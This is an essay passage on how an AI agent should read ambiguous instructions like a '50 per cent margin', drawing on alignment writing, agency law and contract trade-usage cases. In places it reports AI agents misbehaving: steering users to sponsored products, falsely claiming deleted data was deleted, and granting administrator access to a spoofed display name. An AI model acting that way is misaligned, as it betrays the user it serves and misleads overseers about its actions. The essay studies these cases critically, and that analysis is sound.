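Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws similar distinctions among the things an AI system might follow. An agent aligned with instructions does what the principal tells it to do, and one aligned with expressed intentions does what she intends it to do. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI systems, restates Gabriel's idea of alignment with informed preferences as doing what the principal would want if she were rational and informed. Gabriel reports a relatively clear consensus among technical researchers against agents that follow instructions extremely literally. He also warns that even clearly expressed intentions can be faulty.

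The owner's intentions imply a price of $60, and her informed preferences imply $75. Instructions are harder to place, because an agent that charges $80 has given a business word its normal business sense, as a competent assistant usually should, and isn't being absurdly literal. The agent therefore can't tell that anything is wrong from the advice to prefer intentions to literal instructions. Gabriel's category is also *expressed* intentions, and the owner expressed hers in a word that most accountants would read differently.

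His list also includes revealed preferences, which are the preferences a principal shows through her behaviour. If the owner regularly gives her neighbours a tenth off, her till will show many sales at $54, but she has not asked for $54 on the labels. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align a system with people's values, because preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has learned to put up with).

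Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, illustrated the gap between a request and a wish with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Fred is wrong about where the diamond is, but he means the same thing by "box A" as everyone else. A second Fred might know which box holds the diamond but mix up the labels, and so ask for "box A" when he means the box everyone else calls B. Handing over box B would override the first Fred's request but carry out the second Fred's, even though the action would look the same to an onlooker.

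The owner is like the second Fred when she says "margin" for markup, and like the first Fred when she thinks that $60 will cover the rent. An agent can therefore correctly read "margin" as markup and still have to consider separately whether her plan will work.

### Levels of "do what I mean"

Early writing on alignment also ranked "do what I mean" systems by how much of the user's mind they model. The standard example is an AI told to cure a patient's cancer. At the lowest level, the AI may propose plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient, and people have to reject each one. At higher levels, it takes account of human health in general, then of what its users believe, and eventually of what they would want if they knew more. The same levels apply to the shop.

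| Level | What the agent models | What it does in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Only the task as stated | Prices every item at $80, including those with "$70" printed on the box by the manufacturer |
| Do what you don't know I dislike | What people generally care about | Leaves out the boxes with a printed price |
| Do what you know I understood | What she believes will happen | Notices that she expects $60 while its plan gives $80, and reports the difference |
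| Do what I know I mean | Her preferences and habits | Infers from past prices that she means cost plus half, and enters $60 |
| Do what I don't know I mean | What she would ask for with some further knowledge | Predicts that she would want $75 if she knew about the shop across the road |
| Extrapolated volition | What she would ask for with the agent's knowledge and better reasoning | Prices the stock as that improved version of her would |

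The most important division here is between the first four levels, where the agent tries to find out what its user has decided, and the levels from the fifth on, where it predicts what she would decide in circumstances she is not in. The hierarchy marks this change. Unless people have good reason to trust the agent's model of its user, at the fifth level it should warn her rather than do what it thinks she would have said.

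A user may also stop checking an agent that guesses correctly 99 times in 100, and the errors will then go through. On 2,000 price labels, that would be about 20 wrong prices.

### The case for acting on what she understood

The shopkeeper has the right to set her own prices, and she exercises it through her instructions when someone else enters them. The price is her choice only if the agent enters $60. If it enters $80, it is following an accounting convention instead, and if it enters $65 or $75, it is using its own judgement. $60 may well be too low, but she is entitled to charge it anyway.

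Her other plans also depend on the $60 price. She may have promised it to a customer or ordered flyers that list it. She knows about these plans and the agent may not, so a price that looks better to the agent can be worse for her. If $60 turns out to be a mistake, she can learn from it because she knows what she asked for and can see what happened.

The same argument gives $80 for the franchisee, because she decided to charge whatever her contract requires. The principal's decision deserves respect, and in some cases that decision is to rely on other people's definition.

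### Her understanding is hidden from the agent

An agent can see the owner's words and files but not her thoughts. If nothing she has said or saved shows how she uses "margin", the agent can't follow an instruction to act on her understanding of the term.

This is true, but it counts against judging the agent by what she privately thought, regardless of what the agent could have known. It counts much less against expecting the agent to try to find out what she understood. Doctors cannot see most infections either, and they still treat the one they have evidence for rather than the one that is easiest to diagnose.

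The studies of laypeople also help an agent infer what she understood. Even with no evidence about a particular patient, an agent can know that "chronic" often means "severe" to people outside medicine. Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts fall into groups rather than being unique to each person. If trade words behave in the same way, which the experiment did not test, an agent could cover most principals by considering two or three likely senses.

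The objection succeeds if the agent has no evidence of what this particular principal meant by the term and knows of no lay sense for it. The reasonable reading is then the best the agent can do, and it may get the price wrong through no fault of its own.

### She can claim it afterwards

Suppose the agent charges $80, sales collapse, and the shopkeeper says she meant markup all along. If sales had gone well, she might have kept quiet. A rule that depends on her private understanding therefore seems to let her choose the meaning after she has seen the result.

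This can happen even if she is honest. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes four experiments by Keysar in which participants read about conversations that ended in an ambiguous remark. Some participants had private information that made the remark sarcastic. They were more likely to think that the person addressed would notice the sarcasm, even though that person didn't have the information. Similarly, a shopkeeper who knows she meant $60 may sincerely believe that anyone would have understood that.

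A principal who says "I meant markup" often adds "You should have known", but these are separate claims, and the first can be true when the second is false. Evidence from before the result supports the first claim much better than the principal's word afterward. Last year's price list, for example, can't have been written to support the principal's side of this year's dispute. If the agent records how it read the term, and why, before it changes any prices, that record also helps check the second claim.

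More basically, the objection concerns disputes. When the agent is deciding what to enter in the till, there is no result yet, so nobody can exploit hindsight. Some people will later lie about what they meant, which is a reason to be careful about evidence, but $80 is still not the price the honest owner asked for.

### It may rest on a mistake

Gabriel's point about faulty intentions applies to the owner, since she cannot pay her rent from this stock at $60. If she would be grateful for the correction, carrying out her current plan can seem pedantic or even unkind.

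What the owner would want depends on her mistake. Under the correction test, if she is wrong about the word, she would still want a price of $60, so the agent can enter $60 and mention that accountants call this a 50 per cent markup. Her mistake about the rent is about a sum, so no theory of what "margin" means will correct it.

The objection therefore shows that an agent should care about the principal's mistakes, but not that the agent should act as though she had already corrected them.

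### Telling her and deciding for her

The agent can tell the principal about the rent: "At $60, 200 sales would bring in $4,000 after the cost of the stock, and the rent is $5,000." Or it can enter $65 and say nothing. If the agent has all the facts right and she would have chosen $65 anyway, the labels will show the same price either way.

But the agent often won't have all the facts. If it tells the shopkeeper what it knows, she may answer that greetings cards bring in the other $1,000, or that she wants the stock gone before a refit. Silent substitution would miss this information. It would also require the agent to decide which facts an informed version of her would know. The rent points to $65, the competitor to $75, and a report that customers in the area are cutting back might point below $60. *Position* notes that researchers who rely on informed preferences have to apply "a corrective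 lens or filter" to the preferences they observe, and in the shop the agent would be choosing that correction.

Silent substitution also leaves her mistakenly believing that cost plus half covers the rent, and she will use the same calculation when she orders next season's stock. Her later instructions will be based on the wrong price. If she asks for 10 per cent off at the weekend, she expects $54 and may advertise it, but customers will pay $58.50 at the till.

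Entering $60 with a note about the rent gives her the same information as entering $65 with a note, and it keeps the price she chose. If the agent enters $65, her customers pay a price she didn't choose until she reads the note and changes it back. Even so, entering $65 with a note is more honest than entering it without one.

An agent can also sway the principal's decision by choosing which facts to tell her. If it mentions the competitor's $85 but not the customers who are cutting back, it steers her towards a higher price while appearing only to inform her. If it comments on every instruction, she will soon stop reading the comments. It should raise only the mistakes that would matter to her, and include the facts that count against its own view.

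If she still says $60 after hearing about the rent, the agent should enter $60, even if it had predicted that an informed shopkeeper would choose $65. Her answer is now better evidence of her informed preference than the agent's prediction.

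## The rule from agency law, and whether it fits AI agents

American courts have a rule for how human agents should interpret the instructions they are given. The rule is in Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts and legislatures widely treat this one as authoritative, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

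The section defines actual authority as the power to act for a principal that an agent gets from what the principal has expressed to it. If a human agent had actual authority to charge $80, $80 is legally the shopkeeper's own price, even if she meant a different one. If the agent charged $80 without that authority, it went beyond its instructions.

### What the agent understands when it acts

Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent may do what the principal's "manifestations" designate or imply, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Manifestations are the words and conduct a principal uses to express what she wants.

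The agent must actually hold this understanding, and it must be reasonable. Open Casebook describes Anne, who manages a photographer's business and has permission to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. A line printed on the back of one cheque makes endorsement a release of all claims against the publisher. Anne believes she may bank cheques but do nothing else that binds the photographer. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a Restatement comment that an agent has no actual authority for an act unless it reasonably believes the principal consented to it. So Anne has no actual authority to give up the claims, despite the words above her signature. Likewise, an agent that has worked out that the shopkeeper wants $60 cannot justify entering $80 by citing an accounting textbook.

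The agent's authority depends on its understanding at the moment it acts. Suppose the shopkeeper sends her instruction on Monday and the agent starts on 2,000 price labels on Thursday, reading "margin" as accountants do. Halfway through, it opens last year's price list and sees that she uses the word to mean markup. If its first reading was reasonable, it had authority to print the first thousand labels at $80. The discovery doesn't undo that authority, but the agent has none to print the second thousand at the same price.

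### Meanings the agent knows, and meanings it has to infer

An interpretation is reasonable under section 2.02 if it reflects "any meaning known by the agent to be ascribed by the principal". If the shopkeeper told the agent last week that by "margin" she means what she adds to the cost, the agent has authority to charge $60 but not $80, no matter how many accountants would disagree with her usage. The section does not mention experts or dictionaries, so a specialist meaning can matter only as part of the context, for instance as trade usage.

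Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the Restatement, illustrates the point with a menagerie owner who calls his zebras "horses" and sends an agent to buy another "horse". If the agent has reason to know of this habit, it should buy a zebra.

"Reason to know" requires less than knowledge. An agent who has never heard the owner call zebras "horses" may still have walked past a sign reading "Horses" on their stable. Such evidence matters at the next step of the rule, which applies when the agent knows of no special meaning. The agent should then read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, including circumstances it has notice of and its fiduciary duty to act for the principal's benefit. Last year's price list is the same kind of evidence for what the principal means by "margin".

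This step can give the agent authority to charge a price that the principal never wanted. For example, the trained accountant meant $80, but her folder held only the last owner's price list. If $60 was the reasonable reading, the agent had authority to charge it. She can change the price as soon as she notices, but she cannot fairly say that the agent disobeyed her.

The mention of fiduciary duty rules out readings that the agent chooses for its own benefit. Suppose the agent earns a 2 per cent commission, or $1.60 on an $80 item and $1.20 on a $60 one. If the evidence slightly favours $60 and the agent chooses $80 because of the commission, its interpretation isn't reasonable, even though the words can ordinarily mean $80.

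### The principal's objectives

Under Section 2.02, an agent may act on the principal's words and may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In Open Casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. In *Castillo v. Case Farms*, a federal court in Texas held that authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

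In the shop, the agent may therefore print new labels and update the online listing, though the shopkeeper mentioned neither. It probably may not charge $65 to help her cover the rent, because its understanding of her objectives has to fit her manifestations, and it knows that her instruction means $60. Her objective can fill gaps in an instruction, but it cannot replace a price that she has settled. It can also help the agent choose between two senses of a word. If she wants the stock gone before a refit, for example, that is a reason to read "margin" as markup.

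In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, are substitutes who act in a beneficiary's best interests. An agent has a duty to interpret instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time. A trustee of the shop might be right to charge $65, but the agent the shopkeeper hired should charge what it reasonably understands the shopkeeper to want.

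### Two ships called Peerless

Contract law handles misunderstandings differently. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, the buyers had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*, but two ships of that name sailed from there, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, and the seller offered cotton from the December one. The court ruled that the buyers did not have to take the cotton. It gave no reasons, but lawyers commonly cite the case for the principle that there is no contract when two parties innocently mean different things by a term that matters.

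Sections 20 and 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts state the modern American version, in which the result depends on what each side knew or had reason to know. The table applies the contract and agency rules to a speaker who uses a word in one sense and a listener who would use it in another. In the agency column, the speaker is the principal.

| What the two sides know | Between buyer and seller | Between principal and agent |
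|---|---|---|
| Neither has reason to know that the other means something else | No contract, if the difference is material | The agent may act on its reasonable reading |
| The listener knows what the speaker means, and the speaker suspects nothing | The speaker's meaning governs | The principal's meaning governs |
| The speaker knows how the listener will take the word, and the listener suspects nothing | The listener's meaning governs | The agent may act on its reasonable reading |
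| Each knows what the other means | No contract | The principal's meaning governs |

Suppose a shopkeeper agrees to supply a hotel with gift boxes that cost her $40 each "at a 50 per cent margin". She means a price of $80 per box, the hotel's manager means $60, and neither has reason to suspect the misunderstanding. There may be no contract. But if she tells a human agent to sell the boxes at a 50 per cent margin, and the agent reasonably takes that to mean $60 and sells one at that price, the agent had authority and the sale is valid.

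The agent's duty of loyalty explains much of the difference. The hotel and the shopkeeper each look after their own interests, and neither has promised to use words as the other does. When both are innocent, a court has no good reason to prefer one meaning to the other. An agent has no competing interest in what "margin" means, because its reading matters only as an attempt to find what the principal meant. Her meaning therefore governs whenever the agent knows it, even if she also knows that the agent would use the word differently. On DeMott's account, loyalty is part of what makes someone an agent, and an actor who owes it to nobody is not an agent in American law.

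Besides loyalty, the principal's advance consent helps explain why she should have to live with an agent's honest mistake. DeMott describes this consent as an expression of will that stays in the background while the agent deals with others, and that can bind the principal to a transaction she would by then prefer to avoid. When the shopkeeper sends someone to act in her absence, she accepts that they will act on their reasonable understanding of her instructions. The cotton buyers had not agreed to be bound by the seller's understanding. Third parties also need this rule because, as Desai and Riedl point out, nobody could safely do business with an agent if principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the others. Who should bear the cost of the mistake is a further question.

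### Agency law as a specification for software

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, propose to use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and then to find technical ways of meeting it. They don't want courts to treat software as a human agent. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), they explain why the two fields suit each other. A principal cannot spell out everything an agent may do, just as a programmer cannot write a complete objective for a system that acts in the world. Lawyers deal with this gap through implied authority, the authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need, while AI developers train models to respect human values.

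In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, an assistant must get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150, although UPS would cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority, because the job was urgent, FedEx is a common choice and nobody had set a budget.

This case is easier than the shopkeeper's because the principal had stated the result she wanted and left the means open, and all three services promised the same result. With "50 per cent margin", the result itself is in doubt, so wide discretion over means does not help. A pricing agent therefore most needs the part of section 2.02 on interpretation, which gives priority to meanings the agent knows.

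AI training usually aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl also want developers to add loyalty to these aims, along with disclosure that an AI agent is acting on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300, because its developer earns a commission from the more expensive seller. The agent was helpful, since the phonograph was within the user's budget, but it was not loyal.

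### Too many people in control

Cheong and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that AI agents are "not ready to be Agents" in the legal sense, for reasons of control, duties and accountability.

Agency law assumes that a principal controls an agent. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a case that DeMott discusses, the US Supreme Court refused to treat the sponsors of a California ballot measure as agents of the state's people, partly because the sponsors answered to no one. The problem with an AI agent is instead that several parties control it. Its trainer sets the model's weights, a host serves the model, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user types a request, usually without seeing what the others have done.

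This is a good reason not to assume the software is the user's agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of someone who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent. At best, that person is a third party dealing with the airline. The same would hold for the shopkeeper if she typed an order into a wholesaler's AI agent. That agent would have no duty to prefer her sense of a word to the wholesaler's, and the rule for buyers and sellers would be the better guide. So her sentence may need to be read differently in her own till system and in a supplier's ordering system.

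Once it is clear that the agent works for the shopkeeper, however, shared control matters less to the meaning of her words, because the trainer and the host didn't write "50 per cent margin". The developer of the till system may have defined a "Margin %" field as profit divided by selling price. The agent can use that definition to predict what will happen if it types 50 into the field, but not to work out what the shopkeeper meant. If she meant markup, the agent should type 33⅓, which gives $60. Human agents also work for organisations and through intermediaries, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the law still treats each link as a principal and an agent.

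### Whether software can be loyal and candid

The paper examines four duties that human agents owe: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. It argues that AI agents cannot fulfil any of them.

Cheong and colleagues offer strong evidence on loyalty, citing a 2026 study by Wu and others of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when giving commercial advice. Desai and Riedl see a similar risk in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In an example from the February 2025 edition, a shop's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and steers the user back to the shop's own. They observe that if such an assistant were an agent in the legal sense, it would be the shop's agent, not the user's.

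A developer could also bias how the agent interprets a word. Given a hidden instruction to "prefer higher prices where the request is unclear", the agent would choose the reading of "margin" that produced the higher price, and so the larger 2 per cent commission. The shopkeeper would never see the instruction. DeMott notes that a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty, but only if the agent deals fairly with her and discloses the facts that matter to her decision. A general clause in the terms of service would fall well short of meeting those conditions.

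However, an agent can interpret an instruction loyally even when it isn't allowed to carry it out. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent that ignored its provider's safeguards to serve its user could be dangerous, but that danger comes from how the agent acts. A developer can forbid price changes above 20 per cent and still have the agent work out honestly which price the shopkeeper asked for. The agent should then tell her that it understood $60 but wasn't allowed to enter it, rather than decide that she must have meant a smaller number.

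Desai and Riedl disagree more sharply with Cheong and colleagues about disclosure. Desai and Riedl write that developers can require software to inform its principal "with little room to disobey", whereas a human agent has plenty. Cheong and colleagues point to an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the text of the session. They also cite evidence that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. A note such as "I read 'margin' as markup because of the 2025 price list" is therefore less useful, since the price list may not have influenced the reading. A log of the files opened and the prices entered, kept by the surrounding software, is more reliable, although the principal would have to infer the agent's reasons from it.

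An agent that obeys its principal needs to know whose meaning it has found. Cheong and colleagues describe a test in which a false display name was enough to get administrator access from an AI agent. Suppose the shopkeeper's folder contains a note reading "In this shop, margin means markup". If she wrote it, the agent should read "margin" as markup. If it came in a supplier's brochure, it only shows how the supplier would like her to price. The agent should therefore give priority to a known meaning only when it has good reason to believe that the meaning is the principal's own.

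### A standard without a legal duty

Human agents fulfil their duties partly because they can lose money, reputation or liberty. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has none of these to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that developers can program a system to act "dutifully", but that doing so does not create a legal duty.

Both points are right. Adopting section 2.02 as a rule for software would not give the shopkeeper anyone new to sue. But companies can still be responsible for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had wrongly promised him a discount.

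The rule can also be useful to a developer even though there is no legal duty. According to Cheong and colleagues, a duty once used to assess an agent's judgement becomes, for AI, "a design specification" that someone has to encode in advance. They present this as a difficulty, but encoding the duty in advance is Desai and Riedl's method.

Section 2.02 makes this difficulty less serious because it gives an order in which to look for a word's meaning. The agent uses the meaning it knows the principal gives the word or, failing that, the reading of a reasonable person with the agent's information. A developer therefore does not have to list every word that some principal will use in her own way, which nobody could do. The developer can train and test a model on this order of interpretation with invented shops and words. One test might give the same instruction with and without an earlier message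 in which the principal defines her term. The price should change only when the message is there.

### The reasonable person who has read everything

The standard still depends on "a reasonable person in the agent's position", and it is hard to say who that is for a language model. Under section 8.08 of the Restatement, agents must show the care and competence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and those with special skills must act with care that fits those skills. Cheong and colleagues object that AI agents have no such professional baseline. Courts have learned what to expect of a competent broker from licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes. A benchmark score shows what a model can do under certain conditions, but not what counts as acceptable conduct.

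The choice of person matters in the shop example. A sales assistant who has heard "margin" only from shopkeepers who add it to cost could reasonably enter $60, and a bookkeeper $80. A model has probably learned from the writing of both.

An AI agent should read an instruction as someone would who knows both the specialist and everyday meanings of a term and has seen only what the agent has seen of this shop. Such a person knows more about words than the bookkeeper, but no more about the shopkeeper, so wide reading should make the agent less certain what a bare "50 per cent margin" means. Treating the agent as the most expert person whose work it has read would turn every bare instruction into specialist language, even when it came from someone who had never met the specialists. The standard of an average sales assistant would let the agent ignore what it knows about accounting.

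An agent with this much knowledge need not find every word doubtful, because its position includes its job. A sense deserves attention when the task or the principal's history gives it some support. "Margin" can also mean the white edge of a page or the deposit an investor leaves with a broker, but a reasonable person working in a till system would not consider those senses, because neither could be used to price an item on a shelf.

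The agent's position also includes abilities that a human assistant lacks. Nobody would expect a temporary worker to read 3,000 old invoices before changing a price. An AI agent with permission to open them might read them in minutes, so it has less excuse for missing a pattern that runs through them all.

Its memory, however, may be much worse than a person's. Cheong and colleagues note that an AI agent's context resets between sessions. If the shopkeeper explained her use of "margin" in March and the software discarded the conversation, the model cannot access her explanation in June. Yet she told her agent what she meant, and she can reasonably expect that to count. A design standard should treat the definition as known, which would give developers a reason to store it.

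Developers could also begin to build the missing baseline by giving the same instruction and files to competent people from the relevant trades and recording the prices they choose. If nine in ten choose $60, an agent that enters $80 needs a good explanation. If they split evenly between the two, neither reading is clearly unreasonable, and the agent should ask the principal which price was meant. This method would not catch errors that all the participants share, but developers could use it without waiting for decades of case law.

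Reliability would need a separate check. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 frontier agents by Rabanser and others, in which agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. If $60 and $80 are both defensible readings of her instruction, an agent might pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, but her instruction can't reasonably mean that identical items on the shelf should have different prices.

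### What developers tell their models

Developers have already published rules of their own, such as the constitution for Claude that Anthropic released in January 2026. Under it, Claude should interpret a person's immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. The constitution also treats various forms of paternalism as disrespectful, which fits DeMott's view of the agent as an extension of the principal.

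OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec similarly told models to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its literal wording. It also set out a chain of command. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that this ranks instructions from OpenAI first, then developers, then users. OpenAI wants models to follow this order even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. It does not want them to pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. This, too, counts against entering $65 when the shopkeeper has asked for $60.

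Both companies' rules resemble the reasonable reading in section 2.02, but they give less help when a word has two established senses. "Neither too literally nor too liberally" concerns how far an agent may depart from the words, and both $60 and $80 fit the words. The chain of command settles which instruction prevails when two people's instructions conflict, but the shopkeeper has given only one instruction. For her, the useful addition from agency law would be an explicit rule that the agent gives priority to any meaning it knows she gives the word.

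Agency law and OpenAI's rules also classify mistakes differently. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, explains that OpenAI counts a model's misunderstanding of the user's goal as a problem of misaligned goals. Execution errors are only those a model makes on tasks it has understood. An AI agent that relied on the last owner's price list and charged the accountant's customers $60 would therefore have had a misaligned goal, while a human agent who did the same would have acted within their authority under section 2.02.

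A developer classifies misunderstandings to learn what went wrong, while a court does so to decide whether the principal can complain. But a developer who puts every misunderstanding in one category may choose the wrong fix. Further training could help a model that ignored the shopkeeper's own definition of "margin", but it would do little for one that drew a sensible conclusion from somebody else's price list, because that agent needed better evidence or an answer from the shopkeeper.

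## When a trade's usage governs the meaning

Under section 2.02, the accountants' sense of "margin" counts only if a reasonable agent would think the shopkeeper was using it. Contract law has more detailed rules because merchants have been disputing the meaning of trade terms in court for centuries. Those rules were made for buyers and sellers, so an agent can't adopt them unchanged, but they set out the conditions a speaker must meet before her words take their trade meaning.

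### The rules on technical terms and trade usage

American courts give technical terms "their technical meaning when used in a transaction within their technical field", a rule set out in section 202(3)(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which is reproduced in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*. They give other language its generally prevailing meaning. Neither rule applies if the parties show a different intention, and the official comment warns that people often misuse technical terms. The technical meaning is therefore a presumption that evidence about the speaker can defeat.

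A term's meaning depends on the field of the transaction as well as the word itself. The comment points out that "mules" may be animals, shoes or machines. A shoe shop that orders forty mules from a footwear wholesaler wants shoes.

A trade usage is a practice or use of words so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people are justified in expecting it to be followed in the transaction at hand. Section 222 of the Restatement and section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted, both define it this way. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014). Whether a usage exists and how far it extends are questions of fact.

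Under both texts, a usage can give meaning to an agreement if the parties work in the trade, or if they know or should know of the usage. Section 220 of the Restatement states the test for interpretation more fully, requiring that each party knew or had reason to know of the usage and that neither had reason to know that the other meant something inconsistent with it. Section 221 sets much the same test for a usage that supplies a term the parties left out.

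### Horse meat at 50 per cent protein

In March 1930, Roscoe Hurst of Portland agreed to sell 350 tons of horse meat scraps to W. J. Lake & Co. at $50 a ton. The contract specified "minimum 50% protein" and gave the buyer a discount of $5 a ton on any scraps with less. Hurst delivered 140 tons that tested between 49.53% and 49.96% protein. The buyer paid $45 a ton for these, and Hurst sued for the $700 difference.

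Hurst claimed that dealers in horse meat scraps treated 49.5 per cent as 50 per cent, and that both sides knew this. The buyer had asked for judgment without a trial, so the courts had to assume that Hurst's claims were true. The buyer argued that courts should not hear evidence of a usage when the words of a contract are unambiguous, and that anyone who writes "minimum 50%" has rejected a looser custom anyway.

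The Oregon Supreme Court (1932) disagreed. It noted that a bricklayer who works for "$5.25 a thousand" need not lay a thousand bricks, only build a wall of a certain size. If the ordinary sense of the words were enough to exclude the trade's sense, no trade term could have its special meaning. Dealers who want the ordinary sense of a trade term can say so in the contract.

Oregon's statute presumed that people use words in their general sense, the opposite of the modern presumption for technical terms. Hurst could overcome the statute's presumption because the court had to assume that both dealers had used and understood the phrase in its trade sense.

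When the case went back for trial, the judge found for Hurst, and the buyer appealed again (Campbell, 1934, *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co*). The testimony suggests a practical reason for the usage. One witness said that nobody could measure the protein in organic matter more closely than six-tenths of 1 per cent, so a result of 49.5 per cent did not prove that the scraps fell short. Another, who had handled by-products at a packing company for 25 years, said that the trade always allowed a variation of half a per cent.

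An AI agent paying the buyer's invoices could easily make the buyer's mistake. It would see that 49.6 is less than 50 and deduct $5 a ton. Like "50 per cent margin", the phrase looks exact, so nothing in it would lead the agent to check for a trade meaning.

### What counts as chicken

In May 1957, the Swiss company Frigaliment ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from B.N.S., a New York seller. The larger birds, of 2½ to 3 pounds, turned out to be stewing chickens. Frigaliment sued, claiming that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, Friendly (1960) found both this sense and a broader one that included stewing chickens in dictionaries, and turned to the other evidence.

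Three witnesses from the poultry business supported the buyer, but Friendly gave less weight to those who did not rely on the usage themselves. One, who bought for a chain of Swiss cooperatives, wrote "broiler" in his own contracts when he wanted a young bird. Another worked for a company that had supplied the disputed chickens. When B.N.S. first asked him for "chickens", he asked whether it wanted "fowl or frying chickens".

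The seller's witnesses used the word more broadly. One said that everything was a chicken except a goose, a duck and a turkey, though he added that a customer had to specify which kind. Department of Agriculture regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken, and the contract mentioned government grading. B.N.S. had also asked the buyer's representative in New York what kind of chickens he wanted. According to the seller, he answered "any kind of chickens".

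The price also weakened the buyer's case. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that weight cost 35 to 37 cents and the seller could get stewing chickens for 30. On the buyer's reading, the seller had agreed to lose at least 2 cents a pound on 125,000 pounds of chicken, or $2,500.

Even a clear usage might not have bound B.N.S., which was new to the poultry trade. Friendly required proof that B.N.S. actually knew of the usage, or that the usage was so generally known that he could infer B.N.S. knew of it. For the second kind of proof, he relied on the strict test in *Walls v. Bailey*, an 1872 New York case, which required a usage to be long established, notorious and universal.

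Friendly dismissed the claim because the buyer had not met its burden of proving that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense. He did not hold that the word always includes stewing chickens. The seller's private belief counted only because it matched a dictionary meaning, the regulations, some trade usage and the market.

His treatment of the witnesses is useful outside court. Specialists who add a qualifying word whenever money is at stake probably doubt that others will understand the term alone as they do. An accountant's textbook might suggest that shops take "margin" to mean margin on selling price, but that evidence is weaker if the accountant's letters to shops always use the full phrase "margin on selling price".

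### A painter new to the trade

Gumina, the main contractor for an apartment project in Rochester, New York, hired Flower City, a newly formed company, to do the painting. Federal rules required Gumina to try to recruit minority subcontractors, and this was Flower City's first substantial construction subcontract. The contract set a price for each apartment "unit", for a total of $98,499.84, but it also referred to the plans and specifications for the whole project.

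Flower City thought it had agreed to paint only the insides of the apartments. It asked for another $14,545.17 to paint hallways, laundry rooms, exterior doors and the like. Gumina replied that the contract already covered this work, and cancelled the contract. When Flower City sued, Gumina relied partly on a custom among Rochester builders of awarding painting subcontracts for an entire project.

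Gurfein (1979), in *Flower City Painting Contractors, Inc. v. Gumina Construction Company*, accepted that an ordinary painting contractor in Rochester might have reason to know of the trade's custom. But Flower City was a newcomer, and its president testified that he did not know of the custom, so Gurfein considered it unrealistic to hold the company strictly to it. Both sides' readings were reasonable, so there was no contract, as in the case of the two ships called *Peerless*. Flower City was therefore not bound by the trade's meaning, but it could not enforce its own reading either and got no damages.

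Judge Oakes dissented. Gumina had prepared the contract and told Flower City how to write its bid, so he thought any doubt should count against Gumina. He also gave the itemised prices for apartments more weight than the general mention of the project. Against this, the majority noted that Gumina had budgeted only $101,000 for all the painting and that Flower City expected a profit of about $60,000, which suggests that Flower City had underestimated the work. Oakes replied that nobody could expect a subcontractor to infer the scope of its job from the main contractor's budget.

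Newcomers fare worse under the Uniform Commercial Code. Farnsworth (1984) explains in *Unification of Sales Law* that the Code presumes that people in a trade know its usages, even if they have just entered it. He cites a case in which a court held a fabric buyer to a trade association's sense of "first quality", although the buyer was not a member and did not know that sense. New York had not adopted the Code when B.N.S. sold its chickens. If it had, B.N.S. could not have relied on its inexperience, but Frigaliment would still have had to prove that the narrow usage existed.

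Farnsworth reports the argument that the stricter rule encourages newcomers to learn the language of a trade promptly. That makes sense between strangers who need to rely on each other's words, but it is a poor reason for an agent to misread its own principal. If a shopkeeper in her first month of business misuses a term and the agent charges her customers $80 when she meant $60, she may learn the term, but the agent hasn't given her the help she hired it for.

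### When an outsider takes on the specialist sense

Read together, the rules and cases hold an outsider to a trade's sense of a word when four conditions are met:

1. The trade uses the word in that sense regularly enough to justify an expectation that others will too.
2. The outsider knows of the usage or has reason to know of it.
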